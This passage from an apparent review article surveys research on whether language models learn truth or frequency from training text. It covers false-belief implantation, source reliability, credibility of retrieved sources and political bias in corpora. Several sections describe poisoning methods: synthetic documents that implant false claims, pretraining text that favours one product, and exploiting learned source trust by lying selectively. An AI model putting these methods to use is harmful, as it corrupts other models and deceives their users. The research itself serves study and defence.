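where the sum runs over every wrong answer that his generator could have produced for the problem. Frequency matching now scores exactly 50%. This holds whether the model has memorised the one wrong answer in the corpus or has spread the other half of its probability over all twelve, so a share clearly above 50% means that the model favours the correct answer.

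### Random errors and coherent errors

The table gives the results on the main corpus. "Pair accuracy" is the percentage of problems on which the right answer beat the single wrong answer in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share of correct answer | Coherent rule: share of correct answer | Coherent rule: share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
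| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for the truth at every size. The corrected measure shows one only at 86 million parameters, where the correct answer's share is nine points above what frequency matching would give. The low shares in the smaller models do not mean that they favoured wrong answers, because a model of 3.5 million parameters tends to scatter some probability over strings it has never seen, and the measure's denominator includes that probability. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions, the correct share should have been 100%, but it was 64.1% at the smallest size. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters, so the measure is reliable at that size.

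On a second corpus, where each problem appears once with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference for the correct answer showed up at a smaller model size. The correct answer had 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million, and only the smallest model showed no preference.

Nine points is a modest departure from an even split. If the model gave the right answer a 59% probability on every problem, its average loss on the choice between right and wrong would be 0.710, compared with 0.693 at 50%. A model can therefore lean slightly towards the truth with almost no increase in loss, although the training objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

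The model showed no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule at any size. The correct share was 43.5% to 48.8%, which looks like a slight preference for falsehood, but the false answers were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones, and shorter strings tend to get more probability because they have fewer tokens to predict. Among answers of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The model had learned both systems of algebra and gave them about equal weight.

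The difference between the two kinds of error was larger when the models wrote their own solutions at temperature 0. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems and those trained on the coherent rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap comes from the low temperature, which removes scattered errors much as a majority vote would.

### When the model can predict the error

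The coherent rule is predictable because it gives every problem a single wrong answer. Krestnikov also tested cases in between, using larger models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters based on the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. He generated wrong answers by adding an offset to the correct product, and he varied how the offset was chosen in each corpus. In one, the last digit of a number in the problem selected the offset from a table of ten, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. In others, the model would first have to add up two or three digits, or use all the numbers in the problem.

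| How the generator chose the wrong answer | Share of correct answer, equal lengths |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula using all the numbers, which the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (up to 474 million parameters) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By a single digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The correct answer's share fell as the choice of wrong answer became easier to learn, except that the coherent rule did not push it below 50%. Krestnikov scored that rule against its single wrong answer and the others against a family of about 17 or 18 wrong answers, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the rest.

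The correct answer's share was only 43%, but at 474 million parameters it still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer used in the corpus. On a problem with these average values, the probability would split roughly into 43 points for the correct answer, 23 for that wrong answer and 33 for all the other wrong ones. The low share could also mean that the models were less certain of the arithmetic. Krestnikov could not tell these explanations apart, because the corpora contained different problems and he had deleted the trained models and kept only the ratios of probabilities.

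There was one clear exception to the rule that consistent errors survive. In a separate experiment, the false rule added the same number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although the error was as consistent as any other. Krestnikov offers no tested explanation. In another experiment, he added checks that tied one type of problem to another, and the correct answer then beat the coherent false one in 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4% without the checks. He did not calculate the corrected share for that experiment, but a false rule may well do worse when other text contradicts its consequences.

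He repeated the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs of Wikipedia, altering the names of people, places and other things. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type, and the other replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained the models on an equal mix of original and altered text. With consistent replacements, the models rated the original paragraph more likely than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent substitution in natural language either. With random names the figure was 69.5% to 71.5%. This is not evidence of a preference for truth, because there are so many possible alterations that a model that only matched frequencies would favor the original in nearly every pair.

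The models in these experiments are small, and the evidence is thinner than the number of training runs suggests. On the main corpus the preference appears at only one size. The models above a billion parameters had two runs per setting and were trained on less than half of their corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2% for the correct answer against random errors, so the design of the network may matter too. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from text in which nobody has set the share of truth at exactly half.

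### How often a falsehood is repeated

Frequency had a much larger effect than truth once the errors were coherent. With the correct answer in 40% of the texts and the false rule in 60%, a model of 3.5 million parameters gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs. The figure rose to 85% at 30/70 and 90% at 20/80. Because these percentages count problems, not probabilities, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would put the false answer ahead on nearly every problem once that answer appeared in more than half the texts. The model probably fell short of that because its estimates were noisy, since at 50/50 it was close to even and showed no lean towards the truth.

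Repeating errors in different forms had a weaker effect. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, frequency matching would give the correct answer 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. That is about 16 points above frequency matching, compared with about 6 points when each problem had one error, so the preference for the correct answer did not disappear as the number of errors grew. Part of the increase comes from differences in answer length.

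A liar who repeats one story therefore sways the model more than many liars who each make up their own, just as company C gained in the dishwasher example by publishing the same claim ten times. State media that print a coordinated message across many outlets are the obvious real-world case.

### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov began with an explanation for these results. The loss, in base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits a compression program would need to store the text using the model's probabilities, so training a model to predict also trains it to compress. A set of rules that generates many answers takes fewer bits to store than a list of unrelated answers. If each of 5,000 problems had twelve possible errors, recording which error occurred would take about 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits in all, whereas a coherent false rule would take only one extra line.

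On this hypothesis, a model with limited capacity will keep the correct rules, which explain half the corpus, and will fit the random errors less well. It will fit a false rule as well as the correct one if the two are equally short. The hypothesis concerns limited models because an ideal model would match the frequencies in the corpus, however much capacity it needed to store the errors.

The contrast between random and coherent errors fits this account, but two experiments that should have tested it more precisely did not support it. The main evidence in the paper's first version was a corpus whose generator picked among several false rules at random. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two, but this was because the second rule divided the false half of the probability among more answers, and not, as it first appeared, because the model could no longer predict which rule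 would apply. The corrected share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

Krestnikov then lengthened a single false rule by storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 different offsets in it. If compression drove the preference, longer rules should have lost more probability to the truth. At 86 million parameters, the correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he compared it only with the wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he compared it with all the wrong answers the rule could produce. The models had not fully learned the long tables of offsets and had spread their probability over the entries, which looked like a preference for truth in the first comparison.

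As a result, he withdrew three claims from the earlier version: that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every size. The paper now treats compression as the motivation for its experiments and not as a mechanism it has measured, though its title still reflects the older idea. The experiments support the narrower claim that models can filter out errors they cannot predict, to a modest degree and under certain conditions, while consistent errors usually survive.

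### Contradictions in models that already know something

By the time a commercial model is trained on a new falsehood, it has already been trained on a great deal of other text, and the falsehood may contradict what it has learned. Several studies test this with *continued pretraining*, in which researchers take a pretrained model and train it further on next-token prediction, using documents they choose.

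*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) tested contradictions in which neither version was true. The researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote biographies for them, giving half of the people two biographies that named different universities or employers. They trained four models on these texts and examined the provisional prediction at each of the layers through which a language model processes text. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the prediction became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. In the last layers, the model trained on contradictory biographies became uncertain again and spread its probability over the competing answers, whereas a model trained on only one biography per person did not. The other three models behaved in the same way. This resembles frequency matching, and nothing in the invented text favored one answer over another.

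In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested models on facts they already knew, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that stated either the true answer or a plausible false one, such as Marseille instead of Paris, and varied the proportion of false texts. The models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the texts were false, in 27% to 33% when half were false, and in over 55% when 90% or more were false. Between a quarter and a third of the replies matched neither answer, so with half the texts false, the models gave the true and false answers at similar rates.

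As in Krestnikov's results, the model favoured a consistent falsehood more as it became more common. There was also some inertia, because even entirely false texts did not bring the false answer above about 64%. The change came suddenly after long stretches of stability. Answers about common, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised ones, although we might expect the most familiar facts to be the best protected. The study used only 52 facts and trained on nothing else, so the false claims were far more concentrated than they would be on the web.

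Larger amounts of false text can replace a fact more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that had already been post-trained. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that described a world in which the claim was true, and mixed them with as many ordinary web pages. The claim typically began to appear in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern corpus, though concentrated text at the end of training probably has more effect than the same text scattered through pretraining.

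Documents had the most effect when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Making them look more realistic helped much less. For plausible claims, many passes over a small set of documents worked about as well as one pass over a large set. But for one plainly false claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 with the same amount of training lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

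Prior knowledge gave the truth an advantage that it did not have in Krestnikov's algebra. Plausible false claims, such as an invented event in a golfer's career, persisted when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles or had another model argue against them. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability the model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly it would adopt the claim.

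The model had thus learned the false law without losing the true one, and which of them appeared depended on the question. This is again the difference between voicing a claim and asserting it. It suggests that a model is less likely to adopt a falsehood that conflicts with a large, connected body of other text than one about an isolated fact. Most advertising claims are isolated. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that text planted in a pretraining corpus to favour one product over another shifted the model's answers towards that product, even after post-training. The same method worked for comparisons between facts.

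### Does a model learn what is true or what sounds true?

If connected knowledge helps the truth, the truth's advantage should grow with longer or larger training runs. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that progress was far from steady across checkpoints of OLMo 3 from the general part of pretraining. Each prompt began with labelled examples of obviously true or obviously false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge true claims that sound wrong, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions that sound right.

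This test shows whether a model has learned to separate what is true from what only sounds true. The checkpoints switched back and forth between passing and failing. On a related test with simple sums, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Larger models followed shallow patterns less often, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks.

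Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for shallow patterns and circuits for general rules compete for the network's limited capacity, and that which kind prevails may depend on the text in each stretch of training, though they have not shown this directly. Their results mean that a single checkpoint is weak evidence about whether pretraining favours truth, and that a larger model's higher TruthfulQA score need not reflect a steady trend during its training.

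Predicting text might nevertheless teach a model to tell true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a very small model trained on text in which true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. After one false claim in a passage, the next is more likely to be false too. A model that tracks this can predict the rest of the passage better, so training favours separating true from false. In the experiments, the model first memorised individual facts and only much later developed an internal signal that distinguished true statements from false ones. The paper also reports supporting evidence from full-sized pretrained models.

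Krestnikov's main corpus gives a model little opportunity to judge a claim by the ones before it, because its solutions are short and separate. Ordinary documents give it more, since they usually have one author and run for many sentences. But the accuracy of earlier claims only helps a model predict what kind of statement comes next, and in a passage full of errors the best prediction is another error. Whether the model then answers a plain question truthfully depends on which kind of passage the question resembles.

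## Can a model learn which sources to distrust?

When a model predicts more errors in a passage that already has several, it is using the text to infer what kind of writer produced it. This inference, which averaging and voting lack, is the strongest reason to expect a model to correct bias. To predict a biased author well, a model must learn what that author would say and how it differs from what other people say on the same subject, which in a sense means identifying the bias.

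### Predicting an error without making it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a mistake takes more than making one. A person only has to be confused to make a mistake, but a program that gives that exact mistake a high probability needs a good deal of information about the person's confusion. He compares the program to an actress playing someone she knows well. She guesses which errors that person would make and includes them in her performance, but this doesn't make her equally prone to error.

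Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. Anyone can make a list of large numbers with their prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model predicting the list from left to right would have to factor each number. Yudkowsky concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement even after a model surpasses the ability of the people who wrote the text.

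Some commenters objected that this describes the task and not the model, since a task can reward an ability that the model never acquires. The objection is weaker for bias than for factoring, because it is fairly easy to notice that two kinds of author disagree. However, next-token prediction only rewards the model for continuing to imitate its sources, whereas the actress can stop playing her part when the play ends.

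### How a text gives away its author

With no clue to the author, an ideal model weights each source by its share of the texts on a question. Most text does contain clues, such as a title, a tone or a misspelling. If these clues matter only for what they reveal about the author, the probability of an answer y after some context c is

p(y | c) = Σ P(a | c) fₐ(y),

where the sum runs over the kinds of author a, and fₐ(y) is how often authors of that kind give the answer y. By Bayes' rule, P(a | c) is proportional to how common that kind of author is, multiplied by how likely such an author is to have written the words in c. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes a description of this from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus: "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". The model starts from the mix of text in its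 corpus and revises its estimate as it reads.

Suppose half the texts on whether wet hair causes colds are advice columns, 90% of which say yes, and half are medical references, 5% of which say yes. A model that doesn't distinguish between them gives "yes" a probability of 47.5% and has an average loss of 0.69 on the answer. A model that always identifies the kind of text has an average loss of 0.26. Training therefore strongly favors learning who is writing and how the two kinds differ.

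The prompt then determines which kind of author the model continues. If the opening "My gran always told me" is 20 times as common in advice columns as in medical references, the model gives "yes" a probability of 86%. After an opening 20 times as common in medical references, that probability is 9%. A plain question could fall anywhere in between. If its wording is three times as common in the columns, the model gives "yes" a probability of 69%, even though it has learned exactly what each kind of author says.

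A model can therefore learn that a source is unreliable and still not contradict it. As with the matron's letter, the model predicts best by continuing the text as its author would, and it will contradict the claim only if the context points to an author who would do so.

### A persona for telling the truth

Post-training could supply such a context permanently by teaching the model to answer as a truthful author would. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed how this might work. No single source is right about everything, but truthful sources on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style. A model could then group these sources into one *persona*, and training it to answer in that persona on a few subjects would make it more truthful on others.

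"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" tests this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether Alpaca's answer will be truthful before Alpaca writes it. The probe's accuracy score was about 65%, so the model already gets some information about the kind of answer to expect from the question's wording.

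They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, or from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 9.8% by the first measure. The questions share few facts, so Alpaca is unlikely to have learned the test answers from the training answers. Training on ordinary trivia did not help.

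Some of this improvement may not reflect greater truthfulness. The right answer in TruthfulQA is often a denial, so Alpaca may have partly learned to say no. On 83 misconceptions from a different collection, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered the score to 30.7%.

Their experiment with arithmetic shows more clearly what the corpus must contain. They trained small models from scratch on equations by simulated authors, each beginning with its author's name. Every operation had a true and a false meaning, for example addition and subtraction. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful authors at most 20%. Some authors appeared with only three of the four operations, and the model had to predict how they would use the fourth.

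When each of the other authors in the corpus was either truthful throughout or untruthful throughout, the model answered the fourth operation correctly for a truthful author and incorrectly for an untruthful one. When the other authors were each right about different operations, the model gave mostly wrong answers for an author who had been right about the other three. The model formed a general notion of reliability in the first case only because the same authors tended to be right across operations.

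Joshi and colleagues could also read both answers from the model's internal activity just before it replied. Their probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, compared with under 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers, then selected one based on the author. If large models do the same, post-training only has to change which answer the model selects, which would explain why a small amount of it has a large effect. But this model had four layers and was given each author's name, while large models usually have to infer the author.

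### Learning a source's record

A model might also learn that a particular outlet is reliable by comparing its claims with other text. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with GPT-3, using 60 invented chatbots that two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described differently. For 40 chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet and agreed with one of the two. For the other 20, nothing showed which outlet was right.

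When the unlabelled text had always sided with TechNews, the model repeated TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining chatbots. It did so for 92% when the text had sided with TechNews 75% of the time, and for 60% when the text had sided with each outlet equally. The model thus followed the source with the better record more often than it would have by matching that record, much as a vote does.

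*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a source's record also changes how much a model learns from that source's later claims. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, in two stages.

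In the first stage, the model read definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". It also read separate questions and answers about the aliases, which showed, for example, that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. The strings meant nothing beforehand, so the model could learn only from this text which one marked reliable definitions.

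In the second stage, the model read only new definitions, each again marked with one of the two strings. It saw no questions about the new aliases, so nothing in the training loss rewarded it for treating the two kinds of definition differently. Even so, it later answered questions better about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and larger when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for. They call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

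They also varied how reliable the strings were. When each string was right about half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition fitted the questions and answers. When one string was right for 95% of its aliases and the other was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed the few false definitions from the reliable source more than the few true ones from the unreliable source, so the source's record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim. A writer could exploit this by being accurate about most things and lying about one.

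The model probably did not look up the source when it answered. With the usual word order, a probe could not tell from the model's internal activity which string had introduced an alias. The model seems to discount a claim when it learns it, which would make the discount harder to revise if the source later turned out to be dishonest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage brings the parameter changes from a reliable definition closer in direction to those that improve answers about the alias. They measured such a difference but could not establish the cause.

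The effect also appeared clearly only when the person's name came last in the definition and, among pretrained models, only in those with about a billion parameters or more. One result is hard to explain by trust alone. The model did better on direct questions about definitions with a third string it had never seen than about those with the reliable string, although this reversed when the researchers combined the two stages. All the training text was artificial, so the experiment shows that a model can learn in this way but not how much it happens in pretraining.

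A web domain at the top of each pretraining document could serve the same purpose as these strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that a model then answered questions about them better. Allen-Zhu and Li counted a document as useful if its subject came up often, regardless of whether it was true. A domain label would therefore help a model tell sources apart, but the model would still have to learn from other text which domains to trust.

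### Formal style as a sign of reliability

Most documents carry no such label, so a model must rely on other signs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained Llama 2 on them. Each person's details differed between two styles of text. They then counted how often the model gave one style's version a higher probability than the other's, where 50% would mean no preference.

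| Styles in conflict | First style's version preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

Models still preferred newspapers to novels, by 64.8% to 35.2%, when the test sentences read like a novel, so the preference did not come from a match between training and test styles. It grew with model size in the Pythia family, and two Chinese models showed it on Chinese text.

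Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style because text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they put invented newspaper names at the start of biographies and varied how many neutral biographies agreed with each of two groups of newspapers. When both groups had equal support, Llama 2 showed no preference. When the neutral biographies were split nine to one, it strongly preferred the better-supported group, even for people no neutral biography covered. Similar training removed the original preference for newspaper style over novels when the two had equal support, and reversed it when nine in ten neutral texts agreed with the novels.

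These results suggest that models track a source's agreement with other text and use surface signs to predict it. Agreement is a good guide to reliability when most of the corpus is right about a subject. But if most writers share a bias, a source that repeats it will look reliable and an accurate dissenter will not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same danger with conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings. A writer with a stake in the subject can also easily imitate the surface signs, since a press release can have the spelling and tone of a newspaper. Agreement is harder to fake because doing so takes a great deal of text.

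Surface credibility does not always matter, however. In further experiments on implanting false claims, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to name respected people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. None of these changes affected how far Llama 3.3 70B adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced adoption somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The documents all supported the same false claim and contained no competing account. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two versions were equally common, and only style could favor one over the other. Credibility may therefore matter mainly when competing accounts are equally common.

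### Documents that carry a warning

In informal fine-tuning experiments, gabeorosan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that models mostly ignored the sentence "The document below is false". They adopted a document's claims significantly less when the text named a known fiction author as the writer or quoted a credible expert who denied the claims. The proposed explanation is that a model handles a warning better if it resembles something in its earlier training. This fits the account of author inference, because a novelist's name often appears with fiction, while few real documents open with a statement that they are false.

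Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they replaced their random strings with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" definitions better when asked whom an alias stood for, but it did no better with "is" than with "is not" on questions about that person's attributes, such as nationality. The experiments are too limited to show how a developer should label false text, but they give little reason to think that a bare denial is enough.

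### When sources disagree in the prompt

Many assistants search for documents and answer from what they find, so the conflict between sources appears in the prompt, after training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they named a source for each table. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real outlets.

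All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model said one source was more credible after favouring the other when it answered from the tables.

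Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against two identical tables from social media users and varied who supplied the second copy.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, two copies of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, two copies of the table | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

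All the models switched to the social media version when they saw two copies of it, even if both came from the same user. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it moved the models about five times as much as agreement from a second user, which adds at least a little. The models also usually preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named one. A writer with a stake in the answer would therefore gain more by placing the same text in several search results than by appearing respectable in one.

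Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but mostly did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for government over an unnamed source. It also worked on kinds of source absent from the training examples. The tests used plain tables and did not allow the models to reason step by step, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary searches.

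Models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated accuracy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached a wrong answer to a source and told the models that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma's rate of adopting the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 8.8% and then to 58.6%. Claude's stayed near 2% at the two lower levels and reached 20.3% at the highest. GPT-5.4's rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. It is reasonable to give weight to a source that is right 90% of the time, so Gemma's response is not necessarily worse. But the only evidence of the source's accuracy was a sentence in the prompt, which someone with a stake in the answer could have written.

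Knowing more about a subject gives a model some protection against false sources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then grouped the facts by how consistently the model answered related questions, such as those about a mathematician's wider career. When simulated colleagues supported or discussed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the facts whose related questions the model answered most consistently, and by 28.8 points on those whose related questions it answered least consistently. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it replies, the losses were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

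## Do models take on the political leanings of their training text?

Related facts help protect a model against false claims in its training text, but they don't protect it against political opinions in the same way, because no fact settles, for example, how much a government should spend on pensions. A political slant in the text may therefore pass into the model more easily.

### Early evidence

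Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave 14 language models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (liberal to conservative). The older BERT models scored as more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the older models learned more from books and the newer ones more from web text, which tends to be more liberal, but they did not test this explanation.

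"From Pretraining Data to Political Biases" (Feng et al., 2023) tested whether partisan text can shift a model's political leanings. The study continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of similar size, which were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. News text moved its social score by 0.64 points on average.

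*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the American public on 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions. It scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched that of various groups, with 1 as a perfect match. The models that had only been pretrained were closest to moderates. OpenAI's ada, for example, scored 0.822 for moderates, 0.811 for very conservative people and 0.791 for very liberal ones. text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback, was closest to liberals (0.721) and furthest from the very conservative (0.661). It matched all these groups less closely than ada did, probably because it put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, its approval rating for President Biden was above 99%.

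The first result suggests that a model's political lean comes from its training text, and the second suggests that it comes from post-training. Neither group measured the political content of the text its models were originally trained on.

### Counting political documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three models with public training text: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They chose models whose corpora do not overlap, so that shared documents could not explain similar results.

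These corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass. A program holds a fixed number of documents as it reads through the corpus. Each new document may replace one of those held, with a probability that shrinks as the program reads more. The researchers drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main corpus of OLMo 3, and 200,000 from each of the other corpora, except the small DPO set, which they used whole. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text.

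Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents without political content, such as sports reports, counted as neutral. If only one model chose a side, that side became the final label. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's choice became the final label.

| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
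|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | End of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3 answer comparisons | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, but only about one in twenty pretraining documents leans either way. The post-training sets contain about half as much political text, but that text is much more one-sided. Of the documents that lean, 64% lean left in Dolma 3 and 86% in the SFT set.

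On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. They must make this mistake much less often on ordinary web pages, since they labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right. But because most of Dolma 3 is neutral, even a small error rate on neutral pages could account for a good part of that 6%.

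As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at where documents came from. They took 94 of the most visited American news sites, whose articles human annotators had rated, and found that 74 published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. Documents from those 74 sites made up 1.34% of RefinedWeb, compared with 0.22% from the other 20. The 74 sites also had the larger share in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3.

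### Comparing the corpora with the models

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether the models took the same positions as their training text on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, migration, welfare and free markets. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy. A corpus's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two, so it ranges from −1 (unanimous opposition) to 1 (unanimous support). In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59.

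The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six forms, including a negated one, combined these with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1. This produced 2,160 answers per statement and reduced the influence of any one wording.

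The models' political stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training text. The OLMo 3 base model had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and the SFT checkpoint had a correlation of 0.96 with the SFT examples. Falcon 2 had a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which could be due to chance, and many of its answers were unusable. The OLMo 3 checkpoints all leaned in the same direction on each issue, and post-training mostly made the stances stronger.

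These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from eight issues, and five of the seven comparisons involve OLMo 3. The four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match almost any of them about as well as its own corpus.

The choice of issues adds to the problem, because the left tends to support four of the policies, such as environmental protection, and to oppose the other four, such as free-market economics. Any model and corpus that both lean left will therefore have high scores on the same four policies and low scores on the other four. By the study's counts for RefinedWeb, a hypothetical model that leaned left by exactly the same amount on all eight issues would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. The results are good evidence that models and corpora lean the same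 way, but do not establish that a model follows its corpus issue by issue.

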